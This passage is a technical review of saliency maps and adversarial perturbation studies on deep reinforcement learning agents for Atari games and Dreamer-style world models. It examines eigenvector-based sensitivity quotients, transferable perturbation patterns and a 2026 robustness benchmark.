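$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{v_{S'}^\top L(S)\,v_{S'}}{v_S^\top L(S)\,v_S}.$$

The numerator is the mean squared component of the gradients in $S$ along the principal direction of the other set, $S'$. The denominator, $\lambda_1$, is the same quantity along the principal direction of $S$. A quotient of 0.5 means the principal direction of $S'$ accounts for half as much of the squared gradient in $S$ as the principal direction of $S$ does.

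The quotient lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative, because the numerator is an average of squares, $\frac1n\sum_i(v_{S'}^\top g_i)^2$, and the denominator is positive unless every gradient is zero. It cannot exceed 1, because $v_S$ is by definition the unit vector that maximises $z^\top L(S)z$.

It is not quite a measure of how similar two images are. Let $\lambda_1\geq\lambda_2\geq\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $L(S)$, and let $c_k$ be the squared cosine of the angle between $v_{S'}$ and the $k$-th eigenvector. Then

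$$\Lambda(S',S)=c_1+\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}c_2+\frac{\lambda_3}{\lambda_1}c_3+\dots$$

If the first two eigenvalues are equal, $v_{S'}$ can be at right angles to $v_S$ and still have a quotient of 1. So unless the first eigenvalue is well above the second, a high quotient doesn't show that the two images match. A low quotient does show that they differ. None of the terms is negative, so $c_1$ is at most $\Lambda$, and the angle between the images is at least $\arccos\sqrt{\Lambda}$.

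A quotient near zero is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. If $v_{S'}$ were a random direction among $d$ pixels, its expected quotient would be $1/(dp)$, where $p$ is the share of the total squared gradient that the top direction explains. With 7,056 pixels and a share of 5%, the expected quotient is about 0.003. Korkmaz does not report the share for any game, so readers cannot calculate the benchmark or tell how much weight to give a high quotient.

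### The experiments

Korkmaz tested policies for Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong, some trained with double DQN and some with SA-DDQN. Each set of states $S$ came from 10 episodes. Korkmaz used a second run without alterations to measure how much the principal direction varies by itself, and altered the images the agent received in further runs.

The Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, elastic-net and Nesterov momentum attacks supplied adversarial changes. The elastic-net attack adds an $\ell_1$ penalty to Carlini–Wagner, which favours changing fewer pixels. The Nesterov momentum attack, with a bound of $\epsilon=0.001$, takes repeated gradient steps, carries over part of each step to the next and measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current image.

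The other alterations were a change of brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, a rotation, a change of perspective, and a blur. These natural alterations come from Korkmaz's 2023 study, which measured how much they reduced the reward. The table gives the ratio between each run and the original, rounded to three decimals.

| Run compared with the original | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
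|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, unaltered | 0.992 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.493 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.950 | 0.284 | 0.162 | 0.041 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.787 | 0.341 | 0.383 | 0.344 |
| DeepFool | 0.687 | 0.175 | 0.535 | 0.328 |
| Elastic net | 0.726 | 0.309 | 0.525 | 0.105 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.868 | 0.310 | 0.437 | 0.168 |
| JPEG compression | 0.906 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.493 |
| Rotation | 0.138 | 0.295 | 0.335 | 0.136 |
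| Perspective | 0.301 | 0.172 | 0.331 | 0.428 |
| Blur | 0.266 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.085 |

Korkmaz gives a ± figure for every quotient but doesn't say whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or something else. Most of these figures lie between 0.002 and 0.08. The one for compression in Freeway is 0.237, about ten times the neighbouring figures, and may have a misplaced decimal point.

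### How stable is the image?

The repeat runs show how reliable a single image is. In Pong, a quotient of 0.493 means that the principal directions of two unaltered runs of the same policy were at least 45 degrees apart. They were at least 29 degrees apart in RoadRunner, 24 in BankHeist and 5 in Freeway. Ten episodes are evidently too few to produce a stable image for Pong, or else a few states with very long gradients dominate each run and differ between runs.

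The Freeway quotient of 0.99 looks much better, but its meaning depends on how much the two runs differed. Wang and colleagues note that an Atari game is deterministic from a given starting point, so they begin their test games with up to 30 idle actions to vary that point. Korkmaz attributes the differences between repeat runs to randomness in the game but does not describe its source. If the two Freeway runs went through nearly the same frames, a quotient of 0.99 would be expected from any network.

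Korkmaz describes the image for Pong in the most detail. In the unaltered run, the image emphasises the strip where the agent's paddle moves up and down. The values are positive in the middle of the strip and turn negative towards its boundary. The image from the run with JPEG compression has a similar emphasis "but with the signs reversed".

The reversal carries no information, because if $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and which of the two a program returns depends on details of the software. The quotient is the same for both because it squares the components. The contrast within one image is informative, since opposite signs in the middle and at the boundary mean that, along this direction, brightening the middle has the same kind of effect on the loss as darkening the boundary.

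The compression run in Pong also has a quotient of 0.49341, against 0.4934 for the repeat run. Korkmaz calls it the second-highest value, but the two are tied to the precision given. Compression therefore had no measurable effect on the Pong image beyond that of repeating the run. The tie fits her remark that the two images look alike, but a quotient of 0.49 again means an angle of at least 45 degrees, so images that look alike can still differ considerably.

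### Moving objects fade from the image

The image emphasises the paddle's strip, even though a policy that plays Pong well should respond to the ball at least as strongly as to the paddle. Pooling favours sensitivity that stays in one place on the screen, so the policy may not be neglecting the ball.

Suppose a one-pixel object appears equally often at each of 100 positions. In every state, the derivative is 1 at the object's pixel and 0.2 at one fixed pixel in the scenery, so the object matters five times as much as the scenery in any single frame. Across all the states, though, the object's contribution is spread over 100 pixels, while the scenery's always falls on the same one. The principal direction therefore has a weight of 0.894 on the scenery pixel and 0.045 on each of the object's positions, which makes the scenery 20 times as bright as the object in the pooled image.

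The top eigenvalue in this example is 0.05, and the gradients have a mean squared length of 1.04, so the image that makes the scenery look dominant accounts for less than 5% of the squared gradient. If the share were 90%, the image would miss little. The share of variance is therefore the most useful number missing from the paper. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the Pong image summarises the policy's sensitivity or shows only a small part of it that happens to stay still.

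In the real game, the paddle moves along a single vertical strip and the ball crosses the whole court, so some of this effect is likely. It would help to show the eigenvectors after the first, and to compute the gradients in coordinates that follow the ball.

### Why a quotient falls

The repeat run has the highest quotient in every game except Pong, where there is a tie. Korkmaz concludes that changes in the non-robust features cause the further drop under an attack, and suggests that RA-NLD could help identify the type of attack.

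The rankings do not support a general signature for each attack. Carlini–Wagner disturbs the principal direction least of the four attacks in Freeway and most in RoadRunner and Pong. DeepFool disturbs it most in Freeway and BankHeist and least in RoadRunner. Korkmaz observes that the images under Nesterov momentum look most like the unaltered ones, and the quotients are consistent with this in BankHeist and Pong, the two games whose attacked images she shows. In Freeway and RoadRunner, other attacks come closer by this measure. A detector would therefore have to learn the pattern separately for each game, and some of the differences are small. In BankHeist, elastic net and Carlini–Wagner have quotients of 0.309 ± 0.052 and 0.284 ± 0.023.

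The quotient can also drop for reasons other than a change in what the network is sensitive to. An agent that receives altered images acts differently and so visits different states. For example, an attacked Pong agent that keeps missing the ball encounters different arrangements of the ball and paddle from one that wins. The average gradient over visited states would therefore change even if the network's gradient in any given state stayed the same.

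It isn't entirely clear which images the gradients are computed on. Korkmaz defines the altered set as the states the agent encounters while it plays from altered images, but when presenting the results, she describes it as the modified states themselves. The quotient measures only the change in the states visited if the definition is right, but mixes that change with the alteration's effect on the gradient if the second description is.

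The quotient is also harder to interpret for rotation and perspective changes, because both move the contents of the picture to other pixels. Since the quotient compares gradients pixel by pixel, it can fall even if the policy still responds to the same objects. If the gradient pattern is fine-grained, a shift of one or two pixels could remove most of the overlap. This may partly explain the low quotients for rotation in Freeway and Pong, both about 0.14.

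To separate these causes, one could record a single unaltered game, apply each alteration to those same frames without letting the agent act on them, and recompute the principal direction. Any drop would then come from the images, not the course of play. For a rotation, turning the gradients back before comparing them would remove the geometric part of the drop. The paper has no such control, so its quotients show that altered runs have different pooled gradients, but not why.

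### Near-ties between actions

Each gradient's length depends on the action gap as well as on the pixels. With two actions and the temperature of 1 implied by Korkmaz's algorithm, this length equals the length of the gap's gradient times the runner-up action's softmax probability.

At a gap of 0.1 the runner-up's probability is 0.475, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.047. If the gap is equally sensitive to the pixels in both states, the gradient in the near-tie is ten times as long. The outer product squares this ratio, so the near-tie counts a hundred times as much in the matrix and could outweigh 99 states in which the policy clearly prefers one action.

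How much near-ties dominate depends on the spread of the gaps. In Seaquest, where Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 0.04, nearly all states would have almost equal weight at a temperature of 1. Even states with gaps of 0.01 and 0.2 would differ in weight by only about 20%. If a game's gaps range over several units, near-ties get much more weight than other states. Multiplying all Q-values by ten, as training on rewards ten times larger would tend to do, can therefore change which states dominate and so change the image, even if the policy plays exactly as before.

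Giving extra weight to near-ties is defensible if the aim is to find where the action changes most easily, because a small perturbation can close a small gap. But changing the action there may barely reduce the reward. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) proposes attacking only when an agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In its Pong example, a perturbation at a moment of weak preference has no effect on the reward. Wang and colleagues likewise describe stretches of Enduro with no car ahead, where the choice between left and right hardly matters.

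The same Enduro example suggests an opposing effect. The map of the advantage stream was faint on the empty road and became strong when a car appeared directly in front. When the choice of action matters little, the gap may therefore be less sensitive to the pixels. This would shorten the gradient, while the small gap lengthens it. Telling which effect is larger would require the recorded gaps and gradient lengths, and the paper reports neither alongside the images.

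Attacks can also change the principal direction by creating near-ties between actions. For example, a policy might have two actions and two input pixels. In 20% of the states, the gap between the actions is 0.1 and depends only on pixel 1. In the other 80%, the gap is 3 and depends only on pixel 2. The slope is 1 in both cases. The matrix entries are then 0.045 for pixel 1 and 0.0018 for pixel 2, so the image shows only pixel 1. If an attack moves every frame to the decision boundary, as DeepFool roughly does, all the gaps shrink to about zero and every state gets the same weight. The entries become 0.05 and 0.2, so the image shows only pixel 2. The quotient between the attacked and the original set is 0.04.

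In this example, the attack changes only how much each state counts in the pooling. The network is the same, the agent visits the same states, and the gap depends on each pixel exactly as it did before. The quotient can therefore fall as steeply as it does anywhere in the table without the attack having exposed any new feature. Rescaling every gradient to the same length before pooling would remove this effect, but it would also give full weight to states where the network barely responds to any pixel.

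### Adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz reports that the principal direction is more tightly concentrated in the SA-DDQN policies than under standard training, and in different parts of the screen. She concludes that these policies still have non-robust features, but in new places. KMAP also gave more concentrated maps after adversarial training, so the increase in concentration appears with two quite different methods, although both results come from the same author.

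The images don't fully support the conclusion that non-robust features persist. Every image has unit length, so it shows where the remaining sensitivity lies but not how large it is. Measuring its size would require the eigenvalues or attacks. Korkmaz also says that certified training still produces "misaligned" policies, but a concentrated image is very weak evidence for that.

The claim about the change of place is more modest, but it also lacks a baseline. The paper reports no quotient between a standard policy and an adversarially trained one, although the formula would allow it if both networks received the same frames. In Pong, two runs of one policy gave directions at least 45 degrees apart, so part of the difference between the Pong images could be ordinary variation between runs. As with KMAP, the paper also does not compare two standard policies trained from different random weights.

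Korkmaz also computes the Fourier transform of each principal direction, which breaks the image down into waves of different widths and orientations. The larger entries of the spectrum are spread more evenly and smoothly for the adversarially trained policies than for the standard ones. Also, if the standard policy's spectrum stretches along one axis, the adversarially trained policy's stretches more along the other. She considers these differences a consistent signature of adversarial training.

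Some of the signature follows from the images themselves. A small bright spot is made up of waves of all widths, so a more concentrated image tends to have a more evenly spread spectrum, and a single bright pixel has a perfectly flat one. A thin vertical line gives a spectrum that stretches horizontally, and a thin horizontal line gives one that stretches vertically. The Fourier results therefore describe the shape of the principal direction in another way, and they add little to the evidence that adversarial training changed it.

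For the last comparison, Korkmaz plots the squared length of the gradient in each state visited over time in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the values vary much more around their mean for the adversarially trained policy than for the standard one. She does not claim this difference for Pong, and she does not plot BankHeist. From these results she infers that adversarial training brings "extreme instability", and in the abstract she describes the oscillations as dramatically larger.

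The plots show "standardized" gradients, a term the paper does not define. It cannot have its usual meaning of dividing each policy's values by their standard deviation, because both policies would then have the same variance. If it means dividing by the mean, the plots show fluctuations relative to each policy's average. A policy with very low sensitivity in most states and moderate sensitivity in a few would then look more unstable than one with high sensitivity throughout. Squaring also exaggerates the peaks, since a gradient three times as long appears nine times as high.

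Larger action gaps alone could produce the pattern. For example, two policies might each have two actions, with gaps that are equally sensitive to the pixels in every state. The standard policy's gap is 0.1 in half the states and 0.5 in the rest. The other policy's gap is 3 in 90% of states and 0.1 in the rest, as might happen if training had widened most gaps but not all. The squared gradient peaks at 1.2 times its mean for the standard policy and 9.2 times its mean for the other, so the other policy looks far spikier on a plot scaled by the mean. Yet its peaks are no higher in absolute terms, its average squared gradient is about 7.5 times smaller, and an attacker would find it much harder to change its action in 90% of states.

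It is an open question whether this happened in RoadRunner and Freeway, but the same data can be used to answer it. Plotting the gap and its gradient separately, without standardising either, would show whether the peaks come from states where the network responds more strongly to the pixels or only from states where two actions are nearly equal in value.

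## Whether the mapped sensitivity does damage

A steep gradient does not by itself reduce an agent's reward. The agent loses reward only if a perturbation changes its action, the new action is worse, and the agent cannot recover later in the game. Several researchers have measured these conditions, and much of this work is again by Korkmaz. Few of the experiments use the maps directly, so connecting their results to the maps takes some argument.

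### The spatial frequencies of the smallest perturbations

In 2021, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method to compute perturbations. The smallest ones altered each pixel by less than 1/255 and still changed the decisions of both standard and SA-DDQN policies. She also compared their shapes across the two kinds of policy.

These perturbations are close relatives of gradient maps. If the action gap $G$ is linear around the state $s$, with gradient $g$, the perturbation of least Euclidean length that closes it is

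$$\eta=-\frac{G(s)}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g.$$

For the toy policy with four pixels this gives $(-0.0095,\ 0.0071,\ -0.0010,\ -0.0005)$, ignoring that pixel 1 is already black. Plotted as an image, this perturbation is the signed gradient map of the gap, apart from sign and scale. Korkmaz's findings about the shape of the perturbations should therefore roughly hold for the map too, as long as the network is nearly linear over such short distances.

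She describes the shape with a Fourier transform, in which low frequencies correspond to broad patches that brighten or darken together, and high frequencies to fine speckle. Writing $\hat\eta(u,v)$ for the transform, the energy at frequency $f$ is

$$E(f)=\sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f}|\hat\eta(u,v)|^2,$$

which she averages over the perturbations. In all three games, the energy lay at lower frequencies for the SA-DDQN policy than for the standard one. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. Only the comparison between the two policies is meaningful here. The number of waves in each sum grows in proportion to $f$, so even pure noise gives a rising curve.

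Each certificate covers only one state, so the successful perturbations of SA-DDQN policies do not refute the certificates. But these perturbations can exist only in states without a certificate, which complicates the comparison of frequencies. In the original SA-DQN experiments, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist had certificates. If Korkmaz's agent was similar, its curve is based on at most 1.6% of the states it visited, while the standard policy's curve may be based on nearly all of them. She does not report how often the attack succeeded. It would be fairer to attack both policies in the same states without a size limit and compare each frequency's share of the total energy.

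This result and Korkmaz's finding that the spectrum of the RA-NLD images is more even after adversarial training can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If a standard policy's spectrum had 20% of its energy at low frequencies and an adversarially trained policy's had 50%, the second spectrum would be both shifted toward low frequencies and more even.

The two analyses also treat moving objects differently. Shifting a pattern across the screen hardly changes its energy at each frequency, so a perturbation around the ball in Pong would count fully wherever the ball was. In RA-NLD's pooled image, such a pattern fades as the ball moves. The two spectra could therefore differ even for the same policy in the same states.

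### One pattern added to every frame

A perturbation computed afresh for each frame demands a lot of an attacker, who must see the frame and run the calculation before the agent acts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz tests how much harm a single pattern does when reused. She picks a random state, computes the direction $v$ to a nearby decision boundary, and adds the same pattern to every state $s'$ of another episode:

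$$s^*=s'+\kappa\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

The other episode can come from the same game, a different game or a policy trained with a different algorithm. She sets the length $\kappa$ so that Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length has little effect.

She measures the damage as an impact,

$$\text{Impact}=\frac{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\min}},$$

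where $\text{Score}_{\max}$ comes from normal play, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ from play with the perturbation, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ from taking the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent did as badly as it could. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the impact for the elastic-net attack first and for Carlini–Wagner second. All the policies had standard training.

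| Game | New direction in every state | One pattern, same game | One pattern, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 / 0.694 | 0.764 / 0.118 | 0.496 / 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 / 0.876 | 0.961 / 0.649 | 0.816 / 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 / 0.038 | 0.612 / 0.019 | 0.910 / 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 / 0.646 | 0.980 / 0.956 | 0.993 / 0.036 | 0.054 |
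| TimePilot | 0.815 / 0.334 | 0.517 / 0.228 | 0.312 / 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.946 / 0.966 | 0.045 |

The elastic-net patterns did far more harm than noise in every game, even when they came from a different game. The Carlini–Wagner patterns were much less reliable. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, those from another game did no more harm than noise. Korkmaz averages over 10 episodes but does not say how many starting states she drew, so a single unusually strong or weak pattern could account for some of these differences.

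In JamesBond, computing a new perturbation for every frame had an impact of at most 0.098, while reusing one elastic-net pattern had an impact of 0.612. According to Korkmaz, this is because the frame-by-frame perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, while the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same one, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the fixed pattern left the agent stuck in a state it could have escaped with almost any other action. Neither a count of changed decisions nor a map of where decisions change easily shows whether a perturbation keeps pushing the agent towards the same action.

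Korkmaz also recorded which actions the policy switched to when its decisions changed. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changed decisions went to a single action, and in JamesBond 34.5% did. In RoadRunner, 27.9% went to the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with the roughly 11% expected from an even spread over the 18 actions. She takes such consistent shifts as evidence that the pattern corresponds to a non-robust feature the policy uses to choose the action it switches to.

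Her own mathematical example suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose a policy gives each action $a$ the score $w_a^\top s$ and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the input raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$ and, if the weight vectors are not too closely aligned, raises every other score by less. A large enough $\epsilon$ therefore makes the policy choose $b$ regardless of what is on the screen. A random perturbation of the same length changes the scores by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

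This argument doesn't require the pattern $w_b$ to appear in the game. A roughly linear network would shift towards one action in the same way whether or not the pattern helped it in normal play. The recorded frames could show whether the pattern helps. If it is a useful feature, its amount in an unaltered frame, $v^\top s$, should help predict when the favoured action earns more reward than the others.

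The most surprising result is the transfer between games. In half the games, a pattern from another game did about as much harm as one from the game itself, or more. Korkmaz infers that different Atari games contain correlated non-robust features, but the result could also mean that many structured patterns are harmful at this size, wherever they come from. Gaussian noise is a weak control here because its contributions at different pixels mostly cancel. A stronger control would be to mirror a harmful pattern, or to rearrange it while keeping its energy at each frequency. If the altered patterns did as much damage, there would be little reason to infer shared features.

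### Transfer to adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz also added patterns computed on standard policies to the input of SA-DDQN policies.

| Game of the SA-DDQN policy | Gaussian noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the pattern from another game came from CrazyClimber. The results show that SA-DDQN training does not remove every weakness that standard training leaves. They don't establish Korkmaz's conclusion that the two kinds of policy have exactly the same high-sensitivity directions, because a pattern can harm both policies without being the most harmful one for either. In RoadRunner, the impact of 0.397 is well below the 0.649 and 0.961 that patterns from the same game had on the standard policy, so adversarial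 training may have helped there.

The Pong result seems hard to reconcile with the SA-DQN certificates, which covered all of that agent's actions in the original experiments. If every state in an episode has a certificate, a perturbation within 1/255 cannot change the first action, so the game reaches the same second state, where the same argument applies. The whole episode therefore stays the same, apart from any randomness in the game. An impact of 1.0 must mean that the agent had fewer certificates than the original one or that some pixels changed by more than 1/255.

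The second explanation is plausible because Korkmaz limits the Euclidean length of the pattern, not the change to each pixel. On a single 84-by-84 frame, any pattern longer than $84/255\approx0.33$ must change some pixel by more than 1/255. If the pattern is spread evenly over only 100 pixels, as it might be in a sparse attack, this happens at any length above $10/255\approx0.04$. Noise of 0.01 per pixel already has a length of 0.84, and Kos and Song's Pong agent barely reacted to noise of up to 0.02. A $\kappa$ chosen because noise of that length is harmless could therefore easily put the pattern outside the certified range. Korkmaz does not report the value of $\kappa$.

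Huang and colleagues had already found that perturbations transfer between agents trained for the same game, but only Korkmaz's experiments support transfer between games. In a second set of tests on Pong, she found that perturbations also transfer across four variants of DDQN. Patterns from Pong had an impact of 1.0 on all four, patterns from another game had an impact of at least 0.966, and noise had an impact of at most 0.075.

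### Brightness, blur and rotation

An agent can also fail without being attacked. Korkmaz (2023) altered the agent's view in simple ways that require no knowledge of the policy and measured how much reward it lost. She used a similar impact formula, with the game's lowest possible score as the minimum. Her tests included a second adversarial training method, RADIAL, which bounds each Q-value under perturbation and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the ranges of the other actions.

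| Change to the image | BankHeist, standard | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
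| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The changes look small to a human. In BankHeist, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. But the changes in pixel values can be large, because a one-pixel shift turns black into white along every sharp edge. The brightness change in BankHeist multiplied each pixel value by 1.2 and added 40, apparently on a scale up to 255. This change is at least 40 times the radius used in SA-DDQN training, so no certificate applies.

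This table can't support Korkmaz's conclusion that standard policies are more robust than adversarially trained ones. In nine of the twelve combinations of row and game, all three policies lost at least 95% of the possible reward, so their losses are too similar to rank. In the other three, the SA-DDQN policy lost the least. Korkmaz chose the perturbation strengths for an earlier comparison on standard policies and did not tune them to harm the adversarially trained ones.

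Her better evidence comes from varying the strength of the change. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel caused an almost total collapse in the adversarially trained policy and had a negligible effect on the standard one. This is a serious weakness, since an ordinary change of display settings could cause the same collapse. The result also fits the Fourier analysis, because adding a constant to every pixel is a change at the lowest possible frequency, where she suspected that SA-DDQN policies are more sensitive.

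The blur result is also consistent with this. Median blurring removes fine detail by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and it barely affected the SA-DDQN policy in BankHeist. Compression also removes fine detail, but it reduced the same policy's reward by 96%. Compression adds edges between blocks of pixels too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lost detail, but frequency clearly isn't the whole explanation.

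A gradient map is a poor guide to damage of this kind. If every pixel brightens by $\beta$, the action gap changes to first order by $\beta\sum_i g_i$, a sum in which derivatives of opposite sign cancel. The toy policy has a gap of 0.3, pixels of $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ and derivatives of $(20,\ -15,\ 2,\ 1)$. Brightening all four pixels by $\beta$ widens the gap by $8\beta$. Darkening them by $\beta$ also widens it, by $12\beta$, because pixel 1 is already black and cannot get darker. No uniform change of brightness therefore alters this policy's action, although changing three pixels by five grey levels each does.

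Contrast has a very different effect. Multiplying every pixel by $\alpha$ changes the gap by $(\alpha-1)\sum_i g_is_i=-6(\alpha-1)$, so a 5% increase is enough to close it. Predicting either result requires the signs of the derivatives, which the gradient map omits because it shows only absolute values. With the signs, both predictions are easy, at least for changes small enough to keep the network nearly linear.

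For standard policies, Korkmaz also compared these changes with Carlini–Wagner perturbations. She used the internal activations of an image-recognition network to measure how different the altered images look. In JamesBond, the brightness change had an impact of 0.913 at a perceptual distance of 0.011, compared with 0.451 at 0.262 for Carlini–Wagner. In BankHeist, however, blurring changed the images' appearance more than the attack did, for about the same impact. Still, she is right that a policy's weaknesses are not limited to perturbations computed to attack it.

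### Do bright pixels make better targets?

If the bright pixels on a map are weak points, changing only those pixels should do disproportionate damage. The attacks by Qu and colleagues, who crippled standard policies by changing one to four pixels in selected frames, come closest to testing this. For each frame, they search for the change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\tilde D=\max_{a\neq a^*}\pi(a|s+\delta)-\pi(a^*|s+\delta),$$

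where $a^*$ is the original action. This score is positive exactly when another action has overtaken the original one. Earlier attacks maximised the overall change in the action probabilities, which can be large without changing the decision.

The score is the action gap with its sign reversed, measured in probabilities instead of Q-values, so the search and a gradient map of the gap concern nearly the same quantity. The map extrapolates from a tiny change in a pixel to predict the effect of the full change, while the search measures that effect directly. The search used no gradients, so its success does not show that a gradient map would have found the same pixels.

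Someone could easily check this by running the same attack, noting which pixels it chooses, and looking up their rank on a gradient map of the same frame. The rank should account for how far each pixel can move in the harmful direction. In the toy policy, the derivative multiplied by this distance is 0 for pixel 1, 7.5 for pixel 2, 1 for pixel 3 and 0.5 for pixel 4. Changing pixel 2, 3 or 4 alone can close the gap of 0.3, but changing pixel 1, the brightest on the map, can't. In this state, an attacker would do better choosing a pixel at random than always choosing the brightest.

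None of the attack experiments described here compares changing a map's bright pixels with changing the same number of random pixels by the same amount. Korkmaz's comparison with Gaussian noise is the closest. But unlike the noise, her patterns both put more of the change on sensitive pixels and push each pixel in the harmful direction, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

The earlier example shows how one could separate the two advantages. In it, 100 of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs have a derivative of size 1, and the rest have a derivative of size 0.01. Suppose an attacker changes 100 inputs by $\epsilon$ each.

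| Which 100 inputs | Direction of each change | Typical change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest on the map | Harmful | $100\epsilon$ |
| Brightest on the map | Random | $10\epsilon$ |
| Random | Harmful | $1.4\epsilon$ |
| Random | Random | $0.6\epsilon$ |

With the right directions, choosing the bright inputs makes the attack about 74 times as strong as choosing random ones. If all 28,224 derivatives had the same size, the choice of inputs would make no difference and only the directions would matter. Running these four attacks on a trained agent would therefore test how much the map's locations contribute to the attack's strength. The experimenter should record lost reward as well as changed actions, since the two can diverge widely, as they did in JamesBond.

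### Maps beside attacks in a 2026 benchmark

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports maps and attack results for the same agents, Dreamer and three of its variants. These world-model agents compress each image into an internal state, learn to predict how that state will change, and train their policies partly on imagined sequences of states. The benchmark has 20 simulated control tasks, half with a robot arm.

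The attacks use gradients of five quantities: the change in the policy's action distribution, the policy's uncertainty, the critic's value estimate (which the attacker tries to lower), the drift of the internal state, and that state's disagreement with the agent's own prediction. The largest perturbations are at least 0.12 per pixel, or about 30 grey levels, far more than in most of the Atari work.

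The researchers measure robustness by the average score over all perturbation sizes, scaled so that 1 is a perfect score throughout. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the four agents scored between 0.60 and 0.82 under random perturbations, and between 0.30 and 0.42 under attacks on the agreement between state and prediction. This is independent evidence, from a different kind of agent, that perturbations found with gradients are much more harmful than random ones.

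Lowering the value estimate did the most harm in 32 of 80 agent-task pairs, and raising the policy's uncertainty did the most in 28, so shifting the action distribution was usually not the most damaging attack. A value map may be more relevant to attacks on Dreamer than on a DQN, because Dreamer's policy and critic use the same internal state, and a perturbation that distorts the critic's estimate can also disturb the policy. In a duelling Q-network, the state value cancels out of the action gap, so a value map might reveal little about vulnerability.

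The timing of the attack also mattered. On four tasks, one variant, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.607 when the attack on state and prediction covered every frame, 0.763 when it covered only the first half of an episode, and 0.826 when it covered only the second half. The researchers attribute the difference between the halves to errors that persist in the agent's memory, but an early mistake may also leave the simulated body in a bad position. Either way, a perturbation can do damage well after the mapped frame.

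For the maps, they hid one patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the policy's average action changed. They scaled each map $S$ so that its values add up to 1 and computed its entropy,

$$\mathrm{Ent}=-\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)\log\big(S(i,j)+\eta\big),$$

where $\eta$ is here a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A higher value means a more diffuse map. They also measured the share of the map inside the target region and the distance from the map's centre of mass to the target.

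The published entropies are all between 0.97 and 0.99. With natural logarithms, the maximum for a 64-by-64 image is $\ln 4{,}096=8.32$, and an entropy of 0.98 would correspond to fewer than three equally bright pixels. The researchers describe several of the maps as diffuse, so they probably divided the entropies by this maximum. An entropy of 0.98 would then correspond to about 3,470 pixels, or 85% of the image. Attacks changed the average entropy of each agent by less than 0.005, which gives little support for any interpretation.

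All these measurements come from the 20th frame of one task, in which a two-part arm reaches for a target. Attacks reduced the share of the map on the target for all four agents, for example from 0.0301 to 0.0181 for R2-Dreamer. The map's centre moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two.

Taken together, these figures and the attack results do not support the idea that a well-focused map indicates a robust policy. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent overall, had the smallest share of its clean map on the target, while Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, had the largest, at 0.0370. Similarly, the attack on state and prediction moved the maps' centres furthest from the target on average but was the most damaging in only 4 of the 80 pairs.

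Four agents in one frame are far too few to establish the opposite relationship either. Zhang, Tan and colleagues rightly use the scores under attack as their main measure and the maps as complementary evidence. Testing whether the maps predict damage would require many frames from every task, comparing each frame's map with the reward lost when the attack starts there.

### Training with the map

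If a map shows that a policy depends on the wrong pixels, training could discourage that dependence. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses saliency to train Q-networks for this purpose, with the stated aim of generalisation. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient maps to decide which pixels the network receives.

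The agents in this study first learn from recordings without rewards. They then receive a small set of examples with rewards for a new task and must perform it without further training. Agents learning from images did much worse at this than agents given exact positions and speeds. Maps showed the image-based agents attending to parts of the picture that had nothing to do with how the simulated body moved, which may explain the difference.

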